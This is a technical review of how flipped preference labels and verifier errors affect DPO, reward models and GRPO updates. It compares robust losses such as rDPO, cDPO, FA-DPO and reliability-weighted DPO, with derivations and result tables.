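In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) model the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features, so the weights form a vector. If the features are symmetrically distributed, random flips shorten the vector that DPO learns with unlimited data but do not change its direction. Flips that depend on the features can change its direction, even when they affect only a minority of pairs.

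Their simulations measured the angle between the learned and true vectors at flip rates from 10% to 40%. The angle error was about 0.15 with correct labels. It rose to 0.38 under random flips, probably because the data were limited, and to 0.59 when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. A loss that corrects for a single overall flip rate brought the learned vector's length closer to the true length but left the angle error almost unchanged for both kinds of flips.

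### Experiments on reward models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on HH-RLHF with up to half of its labels reversed. HH-RLHF is a public set of 160,800 human preferences between chatbot answers. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy on 8,552 unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30%. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

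The compression formula puts the halving point at a flip rate of 25% for nearly equal answers, and at a lower rate for larger differences. Compression alone therefore does not explain why Gemma's halving point came later, although a network trained for a single pass over the data may not reach the optimum that the formula describes. The models' confidence does fit the formula. At a flip rate of 50%, confident correct rankings had fallen from 39% of test pairs to almost none, and confident wrong rankings had not become more common.

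Random flips also changed what the scores depended on. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. Wu then generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the best, and scored the selections with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, although each model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates. Compressing the scores without reordering them would not have reduced this benefit, because selecting the top answer depends only on their order.

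The choice of pairs to flip made a large difference. Wu flipped either the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences or the 30% with the smallest. DeBERTa trained on the flipped labels disagreed with DeBERTa trained on the original labels on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. The latter is close to the 44% from flipping a random half of the pairs. The proposed explanation is that pairs with close scores contribute most to learning. This is incomplete, because a flipped pair with a large score difference causes a larger training update than a flipped pair with close scores.

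The original labels in such experiments may themselves be wrong. Crowdworkers in a separate part of Wu's study agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. Randomly flipping labels also corrects some that were already wrong, so if 16% are wrong at the start, flipping 30% at random brings the total to about 36%.

### Experiments on DPO

Two recent studies used DPO to train models on preference pairs with randomly flipped labels. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with β = 0.01 and two passes over the data. They used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the flips did no harm. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two data sets, with β = 0.1 and one pass. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with a reference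 answer.

| Study and data | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | Not tested |
| Nishimori and colleagues, Anthropic HH | 84.5% | Not tested | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 60.3% | Not tested | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |

At a flip rate of 30%, the win rate fell by 15.5 points in the first study and by about 3 points in the second. The two drops are not directly comparable because the win rates were measured against different opponents. A fixed reference answer can hide a decline, because a model that was already well ahead may get worse and still win. The second pass over the data and the lower β may also have made the first model more sensitive to flipped labels, but neither study varied these settings separately.

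Repeated training on the same pairs can do more damage than the compression formula predicts. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network for 100 passes on 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, with the larger digit as the better answer. With the ordinary logistic loss, its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% without flips to 73.9% at a flip rate of 20% and 58.3% at 40%. The network probably memorised individual wrong labels, since it would still have ranked the digits correctly if it had learned the average label for each kind of pair. Wu's reward models were trained on each pair only once, which may be why their accuracy fell much less.

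*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) controlled the true preferences by using a reward model with 11 billion parameters to define which answer was better, both for the training labels and for the final evaluation. The study used DPO to train T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, on summaries and dialogue with label error rates from 5% to 50%. Below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This pattern matches the steep rise in the data needed as ε approaches one half. The trained model still beat the starting model at 45% errors and fell below it only when the labels were completely random.

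Gao and colleagues also compared random flips with two kinds of error that fall mostly on close pairs, and found no significant difference in harm at the same overall error rate. Flipping close pairs did cause damage in Wu's experiment, which may be because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, so the model was consistently trained on the wrong order for those pairs. In one of Gao's schemes, the labeller prefers the better answer with probability σ(Δ / γ), which is above one half for every pair and any γ.

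In the σ(Δ / γ) scheme, the model learns Δ / γ, so the best policy is exactly the one that clean labels would give with a KL weight of γβ. On the summaries, a γ of 0.9 produced an error rate of 20%, and a γ of 8 produced 45%. Increasing β as well did not protect the policy from any of the three kinds of error, and in some cases it lowered the win rate further.

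## Preference losses designed for flipped labels

Raising β does not protect DPO from flipped labels, so researchers have changed the loss. Some new losses correct for an overall flip rate, while others estimate which labels are wrong.

### A loss that cancels flips on average

The oldest correction comes from the classification work of Natarajan and colleagues. Let ℓ(+) be a classifier's loss on an example with a positive label and ℓ(−) its loss on the same example with a negative label. They look for a replacement loss ℓ̃ whose average over the possible noisy labels equals the loss on the true label. This gives one equation for truly positive examples and one for truly negative ones:

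(1 − ρ−) ℓ̃(+) + ρ− ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(+)

ρ+ ℓ̃(+) + (1 − ρ+) ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(−)

The solution is

ℓ̃(+) = [(1 − ρ+) ℓ(+) − ρ− ℓ(−)] / J

ℓ̃(−) = [(1 − ρ−) ℓ(−) − ρ+ ℓ(+)] / J

Each line subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label, and dividing by J restores the loss to its original size. When J = 0, there is no solution.

Chowdhury and colleagues applied this to preference pairs in a method called robust DPO (rDPO). Both error rates become ε, and J becomes 1 − 2ε. Let w be the answer that the label names as the winner, l the other answer, L(w, l) the DPO loss for the label as it stands and L(l, w) the loss for the reversed label. Then

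rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

When the corrected loss is averaged over a correct label, with probability 1 − ε, and a flipped one, with probability ε, the terms for the wrong order cancel and the terms for the right order add up to the clean loss. The same formula corrects the loss of a reward model.

An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. Chowdhury and colleagues trace cDPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell.

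cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w)

This is a form of label smoothing, which trains the model to give the labelled winner a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. The formulas are similar but change the training in opposite directions.

### Where each loss stops raising the margin

Let m be the margin, meaning the model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the labelled loser. Reversing a label changes the DPO loss from L to L + m, so the two losses simplify to

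cDPO loss = L + εm

rDPO loss = L − εm / (1 − 2ε)

At a margin of 2 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary loss is 0.13, the cDPO loss is 0.33 and the rDPO loss is −0.12.

DPO pushes the margin m up with a force of σ(−m), which approaches zero as the margin grows. cDPO subtracts ε from this force, so the force reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε) / ε), or 2.20 for ε = 0.1, and larger margins are pushed back down. rDPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the DPO force, or 0.125 for ε = 0.1, so its force never reaches zero and its loss falls without limit as the margin grows.

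The rDPO loss corrects for random label flips on average, but it can have no minimum on a finite dataset. Suppose many people label the same pair and a share q of them choose answer a. If the flip rate is ε, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for a is (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which exactly reverses the shift toward 1/2 that random flips cause. But most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, so q is 0 or 1. With q = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a probability of 1.125, which no margin can reach, so the loss has no minimum. Averaging over similar pairs can take the place of repeated labels when a model cannot fit each pair separately, but a large network often can.

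Ordinary DPO margins also grow without limit on finite data, though more and more slowly. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the DPO margin on a mathematics dataset was 465 after 3,000 steps, and 44 when 10% of labels were flipped. The corresponding margins for IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss around a fixed target, were 0.4 and 1.4.

cDPO limits the margin on each pair, but it does not undo the compression. With many labels per pair, it acts like a second round of flips, at a combined rate of 2ε(1 − ε). If 10% of the labels are wrong and the developer sets ε to 0.1, cDPO learns the differences that DPO would learn with 18% of the labels wrong.

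### The error bound for rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far rDPO's learned parameters are from the true ones. For a simplified policy with k parameters, whose log-probabilities are linear in the features of an answer apart from normalization, and n preference pairs, the error is at most of the order of

√(k / n) / (γβ(1 − 2ε))

Here γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the policy can reach.

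The factor 1 / (1 − 2ε) comes from the ratio of noise to curvature. Multiplying the rDPO loss by 1 − 2ε leaves its minimum in place and limits the slope that a single label contributes, with respect to the margin, to at most 1 at any flip rate. The rescaled loss is 1 − ε times L(w, l) minus ε times L(l, w). These two terms have the same curvature before weighting, so the curvature of the rescaled loss is only 1 − 2ε times that of ordinary DPO. Lower curvature holds the estimate less tightly near the minimum, so the same sampling noise can move it 1.25 times as far as in ordinary DPO at a flip rate of 10%, and 5 times as far at 40%.

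The proof assumes that ε is known and that the parameters stay within a fixed range, which keeps the margins from growing without limit. For neural policies, the bound contains a term that does not shrink with more data. The bound also compares rDPO on flipped labels with DPO on clean labels, so it does not prove that rDPO beats DPO when both train on the same flipped labels.

### Symmetric losses

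DPO pushes hardest on labels that the model contradicts, and flipped labels are overrepresented among them. Nishimori and colleagues use losses that satisfy ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K for some constant K. With random flips, the expected loss becomes

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

This is the clean loss multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, so the same model minimises both and the developer does not need to know ε. The logistic loss does not satisfy the condition, but the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + e^m), and the ramp loss do. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1 and is flat elsewhere.

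However, symmetric losses recover which of two answers is better, but not by how much. Whenever most labels favour one answer, the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin, even if that answer is only slightly better. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the resulting policy improves on the starting model, which is a weaker result than proving that it is the best policy under the KL penalty.

With unlimited data and every pair compared, DPO also keeps the right order under random flips, so the theory does not explain why symmetric losses would do better than DPO. A more likely reason is that the sigmoid and ramp losses give almost no weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, so the network memorises fewer wrong labels. The experiment with handwritten digits supports this. At a flip rate of 40%, the sigmoid and ramp losses ranked 69% and 71% of new pairs correctly, compared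 with 58% for the logistic loss. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is also symmetric but gives every pair equal weight. It ranked 62% correctly at the same flip rate, and only 78% with no flips.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method of Xu, Ye and colleagues, gives each pair its own flip probability ε and minimises

−log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

This loss is the exact negative log-likelihood of the observed label. Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased because its average differs from the clean loss. However, its minimum is at the true difference between the answers, given the right ε and enough labels. The loss on any pair cannot fall below −log(1 − ε).

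The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up at ε = 0.1. A negative margin means the model ranks the pair in the opposite order from its label.

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
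| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

FA-DPO assumes that the probability that a pair's label is flipped is a logistic function of the pair's features, such as length. A warm-up stage fits this function, the flip model, to the disagreements between the labels and the partly trained policy. The algorithm then alternates between updating the policy and the flip model. If a pair's estimated flip probability exceeds one half, the policy trains on the reversed label. The method recovers the solution that clean labels would give if the flip model is right, but the proof that the flip model converges assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, leaving out the warm-up lowered the win rate by 6 to 30 percentage points, depending on how the updates alternated.

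Reliability-weighted DPO, from Luo and colleagues, does not model the cause of a flip. It gives each label a weight s between 0 and 1 and replaces the probability of the observed label with sσ(m) + (1 − s)σ(−m). The method assumes that most labels are right and that ordinary DPO already learns roughly the right direction. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the policy with ordinary DPO.
2. Divide each pair's margin by the typical spread of the margins.
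3. Keep s = 1 for labels that the policy agrees with or contradicts only mildly, and lower s as the contradiction grows. At s = 0, the label is fully reversed.
4. Continue training with these weights, then repeat from step 2.

Two related methods also evaluate each label individually. *PLC-DPO* (2026) divides each pair among three possibilities: the label is correct, it is flipped, or the answers are tied. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights the pair accordingly.

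Having only one label per pair limits all such methods, because a label favouring the worse answer may be a flip or a careful labeller's less frequent choice. Luo and colleagues calculate the error rate of an ideal detector that is given the true difference Δ and assigns equal prior probability to a flip and a correct label. It would misclassify the label with probability 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|), which is 27% at a difference of 1 and 12% at a difference of 2. Finding every flip among n pairs requires differences of about log n, or 10 for 20,000 pairs. At that difference, a careful labeller would choose the worse answer about once in 20,000 comparisons.

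### Measured gains

The table compares the methods at the highest flip rate in each experiment. The first row gives the average score from a sentiment classifier, and the others give win rates. Each study used a different opponent or judge, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The last column gives the new method's lead over DPO with no added flips.

| Experiment | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | New method | Lead with no added flips |
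|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews, 40% random | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | rDPO | Not tested |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback, 40% random | 55.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% | Sigmoid loss: 60.7% | 3.0 points |
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback, 30% random | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | Reliability-weighted DPO: 55.1% | 2.8 points |
| Xu, Ye and colleagues, HH-Golden, Pythia-1B, 40% by content | 26.9% | 49.1% | 54.1% | FA-DPO: 78.6% | 1.7 points |
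| Xu, Ye and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B, 40% by content | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% | FA-DPO: 68.5% | Not tested |

In the original test of rDPO, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, and rDPO matched DPO on clean labels. The task was easy because the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores and the model only had to sound positive. IPO scored 0.82, below DPO's 0.88, so its bounded margins did not protect it. Later studies found smaller benefits from rDPO, even when they gave it the true flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues found no gain over DPO, while Luo and colleagues found gains of 3.5 to 5.5 points, though rDPO still performed worse than DPO trained on clean labels.

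The results for reliability-weighted DPO are harder to explain. When trained on flipped labels, it had a win rate of 53% to 55% against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, at every flip rate from 10% to 30%. But it found only about 30% of the flips, and it lowered the weight of 11% to 13% of the correctly labelled pairs. PLC-DPO did equally well, averaging a 54% win rate, although by the end of training its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. The gain therefore probably does not come mainly from finding flipped labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, either because the original labels contain errors or because reducing the weight of contradicted pairs prevents overfitting in general.

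FA-DPO has the largest gains, but Xu, Ye and colleagues flipped labels in a way that suited it. They computed a flip probability for each pair from a logistic function of its features and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. This fixed rule has nearly the form that FA-DPO assumes, although they made the task harder by limiting FA-DPO to length-based features. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, Pythia-1B's win rate was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO, so FA-DPO has not yet been shown to improve win rate on the natural errors in that dataset.

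### Wrong flip rates and clean data

Overestimating ε harms rDPO more than underestimating it. Take two answers with a true difference of 2, for which careful labellers choose the better answer 88% of the time. If the true flip rate is 20% and the developer sets ε to 0.1, rDPO learns a difference of 1.30 from unlimited data, which is too small but closer to the truth than DPO's 0.99. If the true rate is 10% and the developer sets ε to 0.2, the formula gives a probability above 1, so the margin grows without limit even with unlimited labels. At these rates, the same happens for every pair on which careful labellers agree more than 87.5% of the time.

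In practice the flip rate is unknown. For their dialogue experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and chose ε = 0.1 because it gave the highest accuracy on test pairs. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. Random errors in the test labels do not change which setting is most accurate on average, but biases shared with the training labels do. If training and test labellers both favour long answers, a setting that learns this bias scores higher on the test pairs.

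Correcting for flipped labels can increase error when no labels are flipped. rDPO is identical to DPO when ε is zero, but when Luo and colleagues simulated data without flips, methods that assumed a positive flip rate did worse. The relative error (the distance between the learned and true reward vectors, divided by the length of the true one) was 0.445 for rDPO and 0.162 for DPO. Reliability-weighted DPO had an error of 0.178, close to DPO's, because it leaves most labels at full weight.

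### Why a single flip rate corrects scale but not direction

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses a property of DPO that explains what rDPO can correct. If, as before, the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features of an answer, flipping a pair's label changes that pair's gradient by exactly βv, where v is the feature difference between the true winner and loser. This change is the same whatever the policy's current parameters.

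If flips are random, the changes they cause add up to about εβ times the sum of v over all pairs. This total opposes the average effect of the clean labels and so weakens it. rDPO adds a term along the sum of the labelled differences, which cancels the change on average if ε is set correctly. If labellers wrongly favour long answers, the changes instead add up to a vector that points towards length. No value of ε can cancel that vector, because rDPO can only add a multiple of the sum of the labelled differences.

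With random flips and enough data, DPO usually still learns the right direction for the reward vector, so rDPO only restores the vector's length. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, rDPO reduced the relative error under random flips from 0.632 to 0.406 but left the angle error unchanged, because rescaling the vector cannot recover information lost to the flips. Lengthening the vector has the same effect on the best policy as lowering β, so a developer who tunes β may already have much of rDPO's benefit. But rDPO can also undo the reversals that compression causes when labellers compare some pairs much more often than others.

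*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines several kinds of label flips that depend on content. These flips can depend on the features of the behaviour being compared, on how similar the two examples are, or on the margin between them. The paper also covers errors by language models acting as labellers.

Estimating each label's reliability helps only a little when the flips depend on a feature. In simulations of this case, reliability-weighted DPO had an angle error of 0.566, compared with 0.591 for DPO. The method starts from a DPO model that has already learned the bias, so it treats the biased labels as correct. It did much better when 5% to 10% of labels were flipped and all the flips fell on pairs with a large true difference. It then found 95% of the flips, flagged only 0.8% of the correct labels, and reduced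 the angle error from 0.150 to 0.092. Discarding the most suspicious pairs worked almost as well, with an angle error of 0.095.

A robust loss can also worsen the effect of label errors that depend on an answer's content. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences with flips that favoured shorter answers. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a loss designed for worst-case noise, ranked answers less accurately than ordinary DPO.

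Because FA-DPO's flip model treats the two answers symmetrically, it can learn that labellers make more mistakes on long answers, but not that they favour the longer one.

Yang and colleagues remove the K pairs with the largest feature differences, where K is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, because flipping their labels would change the gradient most. This limits the damage from any K flips, including deliberate ones, without modelling their cause, but it also discards correctly labelled pairs from which the policy would have learned the most.

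## What wrong success judgements do to one policy-gradient update

GRPO calculates each answer's advantage using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so one wrong label changes the advantage of every answer in the group. Averaged over many groups, random errors make the update for each question smaller but do not change its direction, as long as J is positive.

### One wrong label in a group of eight

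The table shows the GRPO advantages for the earlier group of eight answers, two of which are correct, first with correct labels and then with one error of each kind. The last column is the sum of the two correct answers' advantages divided by eight, which measures how strongly the group pushes the policy towards correct answers. The wrong answers' advantages add up to the same amount with the opposite sign.

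| Labels | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Push towards correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| One wrong answer accepted | 0.375 | 0.48 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.32 |
| One correct answer rejected | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.28 |

After the false positive, the accepted wrong answer has the same advantage as the two correct ones, 1.29, so GRPO reinforces all three equally. After the false negative, the rejected correct answer has an advantage of −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers. The other correct answer's advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.65, which partly offsets the drop in the rejected answer's advantage.

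A formula from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, shows where the push goes. Write u(y) for the gradient of log π(y | x), the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of answer y fastest. If the verifier accepts k of G answers, the GRPO update for the group is exactly

√(k(G − k)) / G · (average u of the accepted answers − average u of the rejected answers)

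The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, or the square of that in Dr. GRPO. A false positive adds a wrong answer to the accepted average, which cuts the contrast between correct and wrong answers by a third but raises the standard deviation by 12%. A false negative cuts the contrast by only a seventh, because the correct answer is averaged with six wrong ones, but it lowers the standard deviation by 24%. The group keeps 75% of its push after a false positive and 65% after a false negative. These reductions are per error, so which kind does more harm in training also depends on how often each occurs.

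### Why the average update shrinks by J

Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward that the verifier gives. The two error rates then give:

average of r̃ for a given answer = (1 − ρ−) r* + ρ+ (1 − r*) = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) r* = ρ+ + J r*

The mean observed reward, μ, is ρ+ + Jp, as before. Dr. GRPO subtracts it, so the average advantage of an answer is

(ρ+ + J r*) − (ρ+ + Jp) = J (r* − p)

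With correct labels, the advantage would be r* − p. With wrong labels, the false-positive term cancels and the average advantage is this difference multiplied by J. For the group above, if both error rates are 10%, a correct answer's average advantage changes from 0.75 to 0.60 and a wrong answer's from −0.25 to −0.20.

The gradient follows from the advantages. A policy-gradient method estimates the average of advantage times u(y) over the policy's own answers. Since every advantage is J times the clean one on average, so is the gradient:

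average Dr. GRPO gradient with errors = J × average Dr. GRPO gradient without errors

El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for each question separately, with its own error rates and so its own J.

Subtracting the mean lowers the variance of the update, but it isn't needed to make the update correct on average. Without it, an accepted answer would always push the policy towards itself, and a rejected one would have no effect. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard proof that any constant can be subtracted from the rewards for a question without changing the expected gradient. Multiplying u(y) by π(y | x) gives the gradient of π(y | x), and these gradients add up to zero over all answers because the probabilities always add up to 1. A constant reward therefore adds nothing to the expected gradient.

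In practice μ is unknown, so the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, which includes the reward of the answer being scored. Bay and Yearick show that, compared with subtracting the mean of only the other answers, this multiplies the advantage by (G − 1) / G, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. This factor is the same with and without labelling errors, so the ratio between the two average gradients is exactly J for any group size.

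### What the division by the standard deviation adds

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and errors change that too. With correct labels the standard deviation for a question is σ = √(p(1 − p)). With errors it is σ̃ = √(μ(1 − μ)). The clean gradient is therefore divided by σ and the noisy one by σ̃, and the ratio between them becomes

J · σ / σ̃

El Mansouri and colleagues derive this factor for large groups, and they split the noisy variance into its sources:

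σ̃² = J²σ² + p ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p) ρ+(1 − ρ+)

The term J²σ² comes from real differences between correct and wrong answers. The other two terms come from labelling errors on correct answers and on wrong answers, respectively. When p = 0.25 and both error rates are 10%, real differences contribute 0.12 and errors contribute 0.09, so σ̃² is 0.21. This makes σ̃ 0.458, compared with 0.433 for σ. The factor is therefore 0.8 × 0.433 / 0.458 = 0.76, slightly below J = 0.8.

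The factor is at most 1, since σ̃ is never smaller than Jσ. It equals the correlation between the verifier's labels and true correctness, and its square, 0.57 in the example, is the share of the variance in rewards that comes from correctness. Unlike J, the factor depends on p, so a verifier with the same error rates on every question still weakens the update more on some questions than on others.

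Rad and colleagues reach the same result using the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers. This gap is 1 / σ without errors and J / σ̃ with them. In the example, errors reduce it from 2.31 to 1.75.

These formulas use the standard deviation over all the answers the policy might give, but GRPO uses the standard deviation of the sampled group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that dividing by each group's own standard deviation is nonlinear, so equal expected rewards need not give equal expected advantages. The difference is small here. For the group of eight and a verifier with 10% error rates, the push towards correct answers, averaged over every possible pattern of errors, is 78% of its clean value, against 76% from the formula. For Dr. GRPO the same average is exactly 80%.

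Group size matters more on questions where most answers get the same label. Even with a perfect verifier, Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight give 93% of the large-group gradient when the policy is right half the time, but only 54% when it is right 5% of the time, mainly because most groups then contain no correct answer. With labelling errors, this shortfall depends on μ, the rate at which the verifier accepts answers, rather than on p. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) treats the computed advantage as a small-sample estimate of the advantage over the whole distribution of answers.

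### Shifting and scaling all the rewards

GRPO's advantages stay the same if every reward in a group changes from r to ar + b, for any positive a. The constant b raises each reward and the mean equally, so subtracting the mean removes it. The multiplier a scales both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Rewards of 10 for a correct answer and 5 for a wrong one therefore train the policy exactly as 1 and 0 do. *VeriGate* (2026) proves the same invariance for rewards given to individual steps of a solution. Dr. GRPO removes only b, so rewards of 10 and 5 make each update five times as large as rewards of 1 and 0 do.

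Random flips do not cancel exactly in GRPO, although Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues from this property that they do, apart from the extra variance they cause. The average reward is ρ+ + J r*, which does have the form ar + b. If the verifier gave every correct answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.1, the standard deviation in the example would be Jσ, or 0.35, and the advantages would equal the clean ones. But a verifier that makes random errors gives some wrong answers 1 and others 0, and no choice of a and b can turn the same clean reward into both. GRPO therefore divides by a standard deviation of 0.46 instead of 0.35, and about a quarter of the average gradient is lost.

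Hou's experiment does not show which of the two accounts is right. With 10% of labels flipped, two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from correct labels. Only one run used correct labels, and updates that are a quarter smaller need not reduce the gain by a quarter.

Someone who knows the error rates might replace each reward r̃ with (r̃ − ρ+) / J, which equals r* on average. This has no effect in GRPO, because it only shifts and scales the rewards, and GRPO's normalization cancels both changes.

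If a is negative, the advantages keep their size but change sign. This happens when an error reverses every label in a group, turning r into 1 − r. The standard deviation does not change, so if 10% of groups are reversed and the rest are correct, the average advantage is exactly 0.8 times its value with correct labels, as Plesner and colleagues show. Errors shared by a whole group therefore affect the advantages differently from independent errors.

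### Bias and variance

Labelling errors bias an update by making its average smaller, and they add random variation around that average. Collecting more answers or more questions reduces only the variation. With a million answers per step, the average Dr. GRPO update would still be J times the clean one.

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 1 / J restores the average length of a Dr. GRPO update but increases its random variation by the same factor.

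In GRPO, the squared advantages in a group average exactly 1 unless all the labels agree, so labelling errors don't make the advantages larger overall but do reduce the share that reflects correctness. When p is 0.25 and both error rates are 10%, about 57% of the total reflects correctness and 43% reflects labelling errors. In Dr. GRPO, the same error rates raise the variance of the advantages from 0.19 to 0.21 and reduce the average gradient by a fifth.

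Learning depends on the size of the average update relative to its random variation. Suppose that most of this variation comes from which answers the policy samples, and that the size of u(y) is unrelated to correctness. This signal-to-noise ratio is then multiplied by J · σ / σ̃, for both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Because noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, restoring the ratio takes (σ̃ / (J · σ))² times as many answers, or 1.75 times as many in the example. A step that used 256 answers, as Hou's did, would need about 448.

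Groups whose answers are all wrong show the added variation most clearly. With a perfect verifier, such a group has no effect on the policy. If the verifier accepts one of the eight answers by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the policy moves towards an arbitrary wrong answer. Over many such groups these movements cancel because each wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, but each movement still disturbs the policy.

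Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. A verifier with 10% error rates would put at least one wrong label into 57% of those groups. About a quarter of all groups would then produce an update that is entirely noise.

Averaging works fully only if the errors are independent. Rad and colleagues show that the random variation from sampling a finite group of G answers shrinks as 1 / √G when the answers are drawn independently. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) splits the variance of a group's summed gradient into G terms for single answers and G(G − 1) terms for pairs. The pair terms vanish when the answers' contributions are uncorrelated. If errors tend to occur together, the pair terms remain, and a larger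 group helps less.

The effect of label errors also depends on the optimizer. Adam, which both Hou and Plesner and colleagues use, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If errors multiplied every gradient by 0.8, Adam would cancel the factor, as Hou argues. But errors shrink the average gradient proportionally more than they shrink the typical gradient's size, so Adam's step in the useful direction still gets shorter. When noise makes up most of the gradient, that step shrinks by roughly the same factor as the signal-to-noise ratio.

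### Assumptions and clipping

The factor J is valid only if errors are random rather than systematic. If the verifier also favours a certain format, the average reward contains an extra format-dependent term, which does not cancel and pushes the model towards answers in that format. The formula for σ̃ and the averaging argument need a stronger assumption, that errors on different answers to the same question are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that four earlier analyses of noisy rewards make this assumption.

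El Mansouri and colleagues also assume that J is positive. The algebra holds without this assumption, but at J = 0 the average gradient is zero and only random variation remains. A negative J reverses the average update, making correct answers less likely. J scales only the part of the gradient that comes from rewards. A KL penalty keeps its full strength, so it has relatively more influence when the verifier makes errors.

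Finally, the derivation describes a small step from the policy that generated the answers. GRPO often takes several steps on the same batch and uses clipping to limit how far they go. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the answer was generated. Raising this ratio above an upper limit does not increase the objective further when the advantage is positive, nor does lowering it below a lower limit when the advantage is negative. At the first step every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the scaling holds.

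At later steps, the average gradient under label errors may not be a multiple of the clean gradient, because clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. Plesner and colleagues give the general formula, but an example with one token shows the problem. Suppose the upper limit is 1.28, as in their experiments, and the ratio has reached 1.5. The gradient with respect to the ratio is zero if the advantage is +1, but −1 if the advantage is −1, which pushes the ratio back down. If errors reverse the sign of a positive advantage 10% of the time, the average gradient is −0.1, which is not a multiple of the clean gradient of zero.

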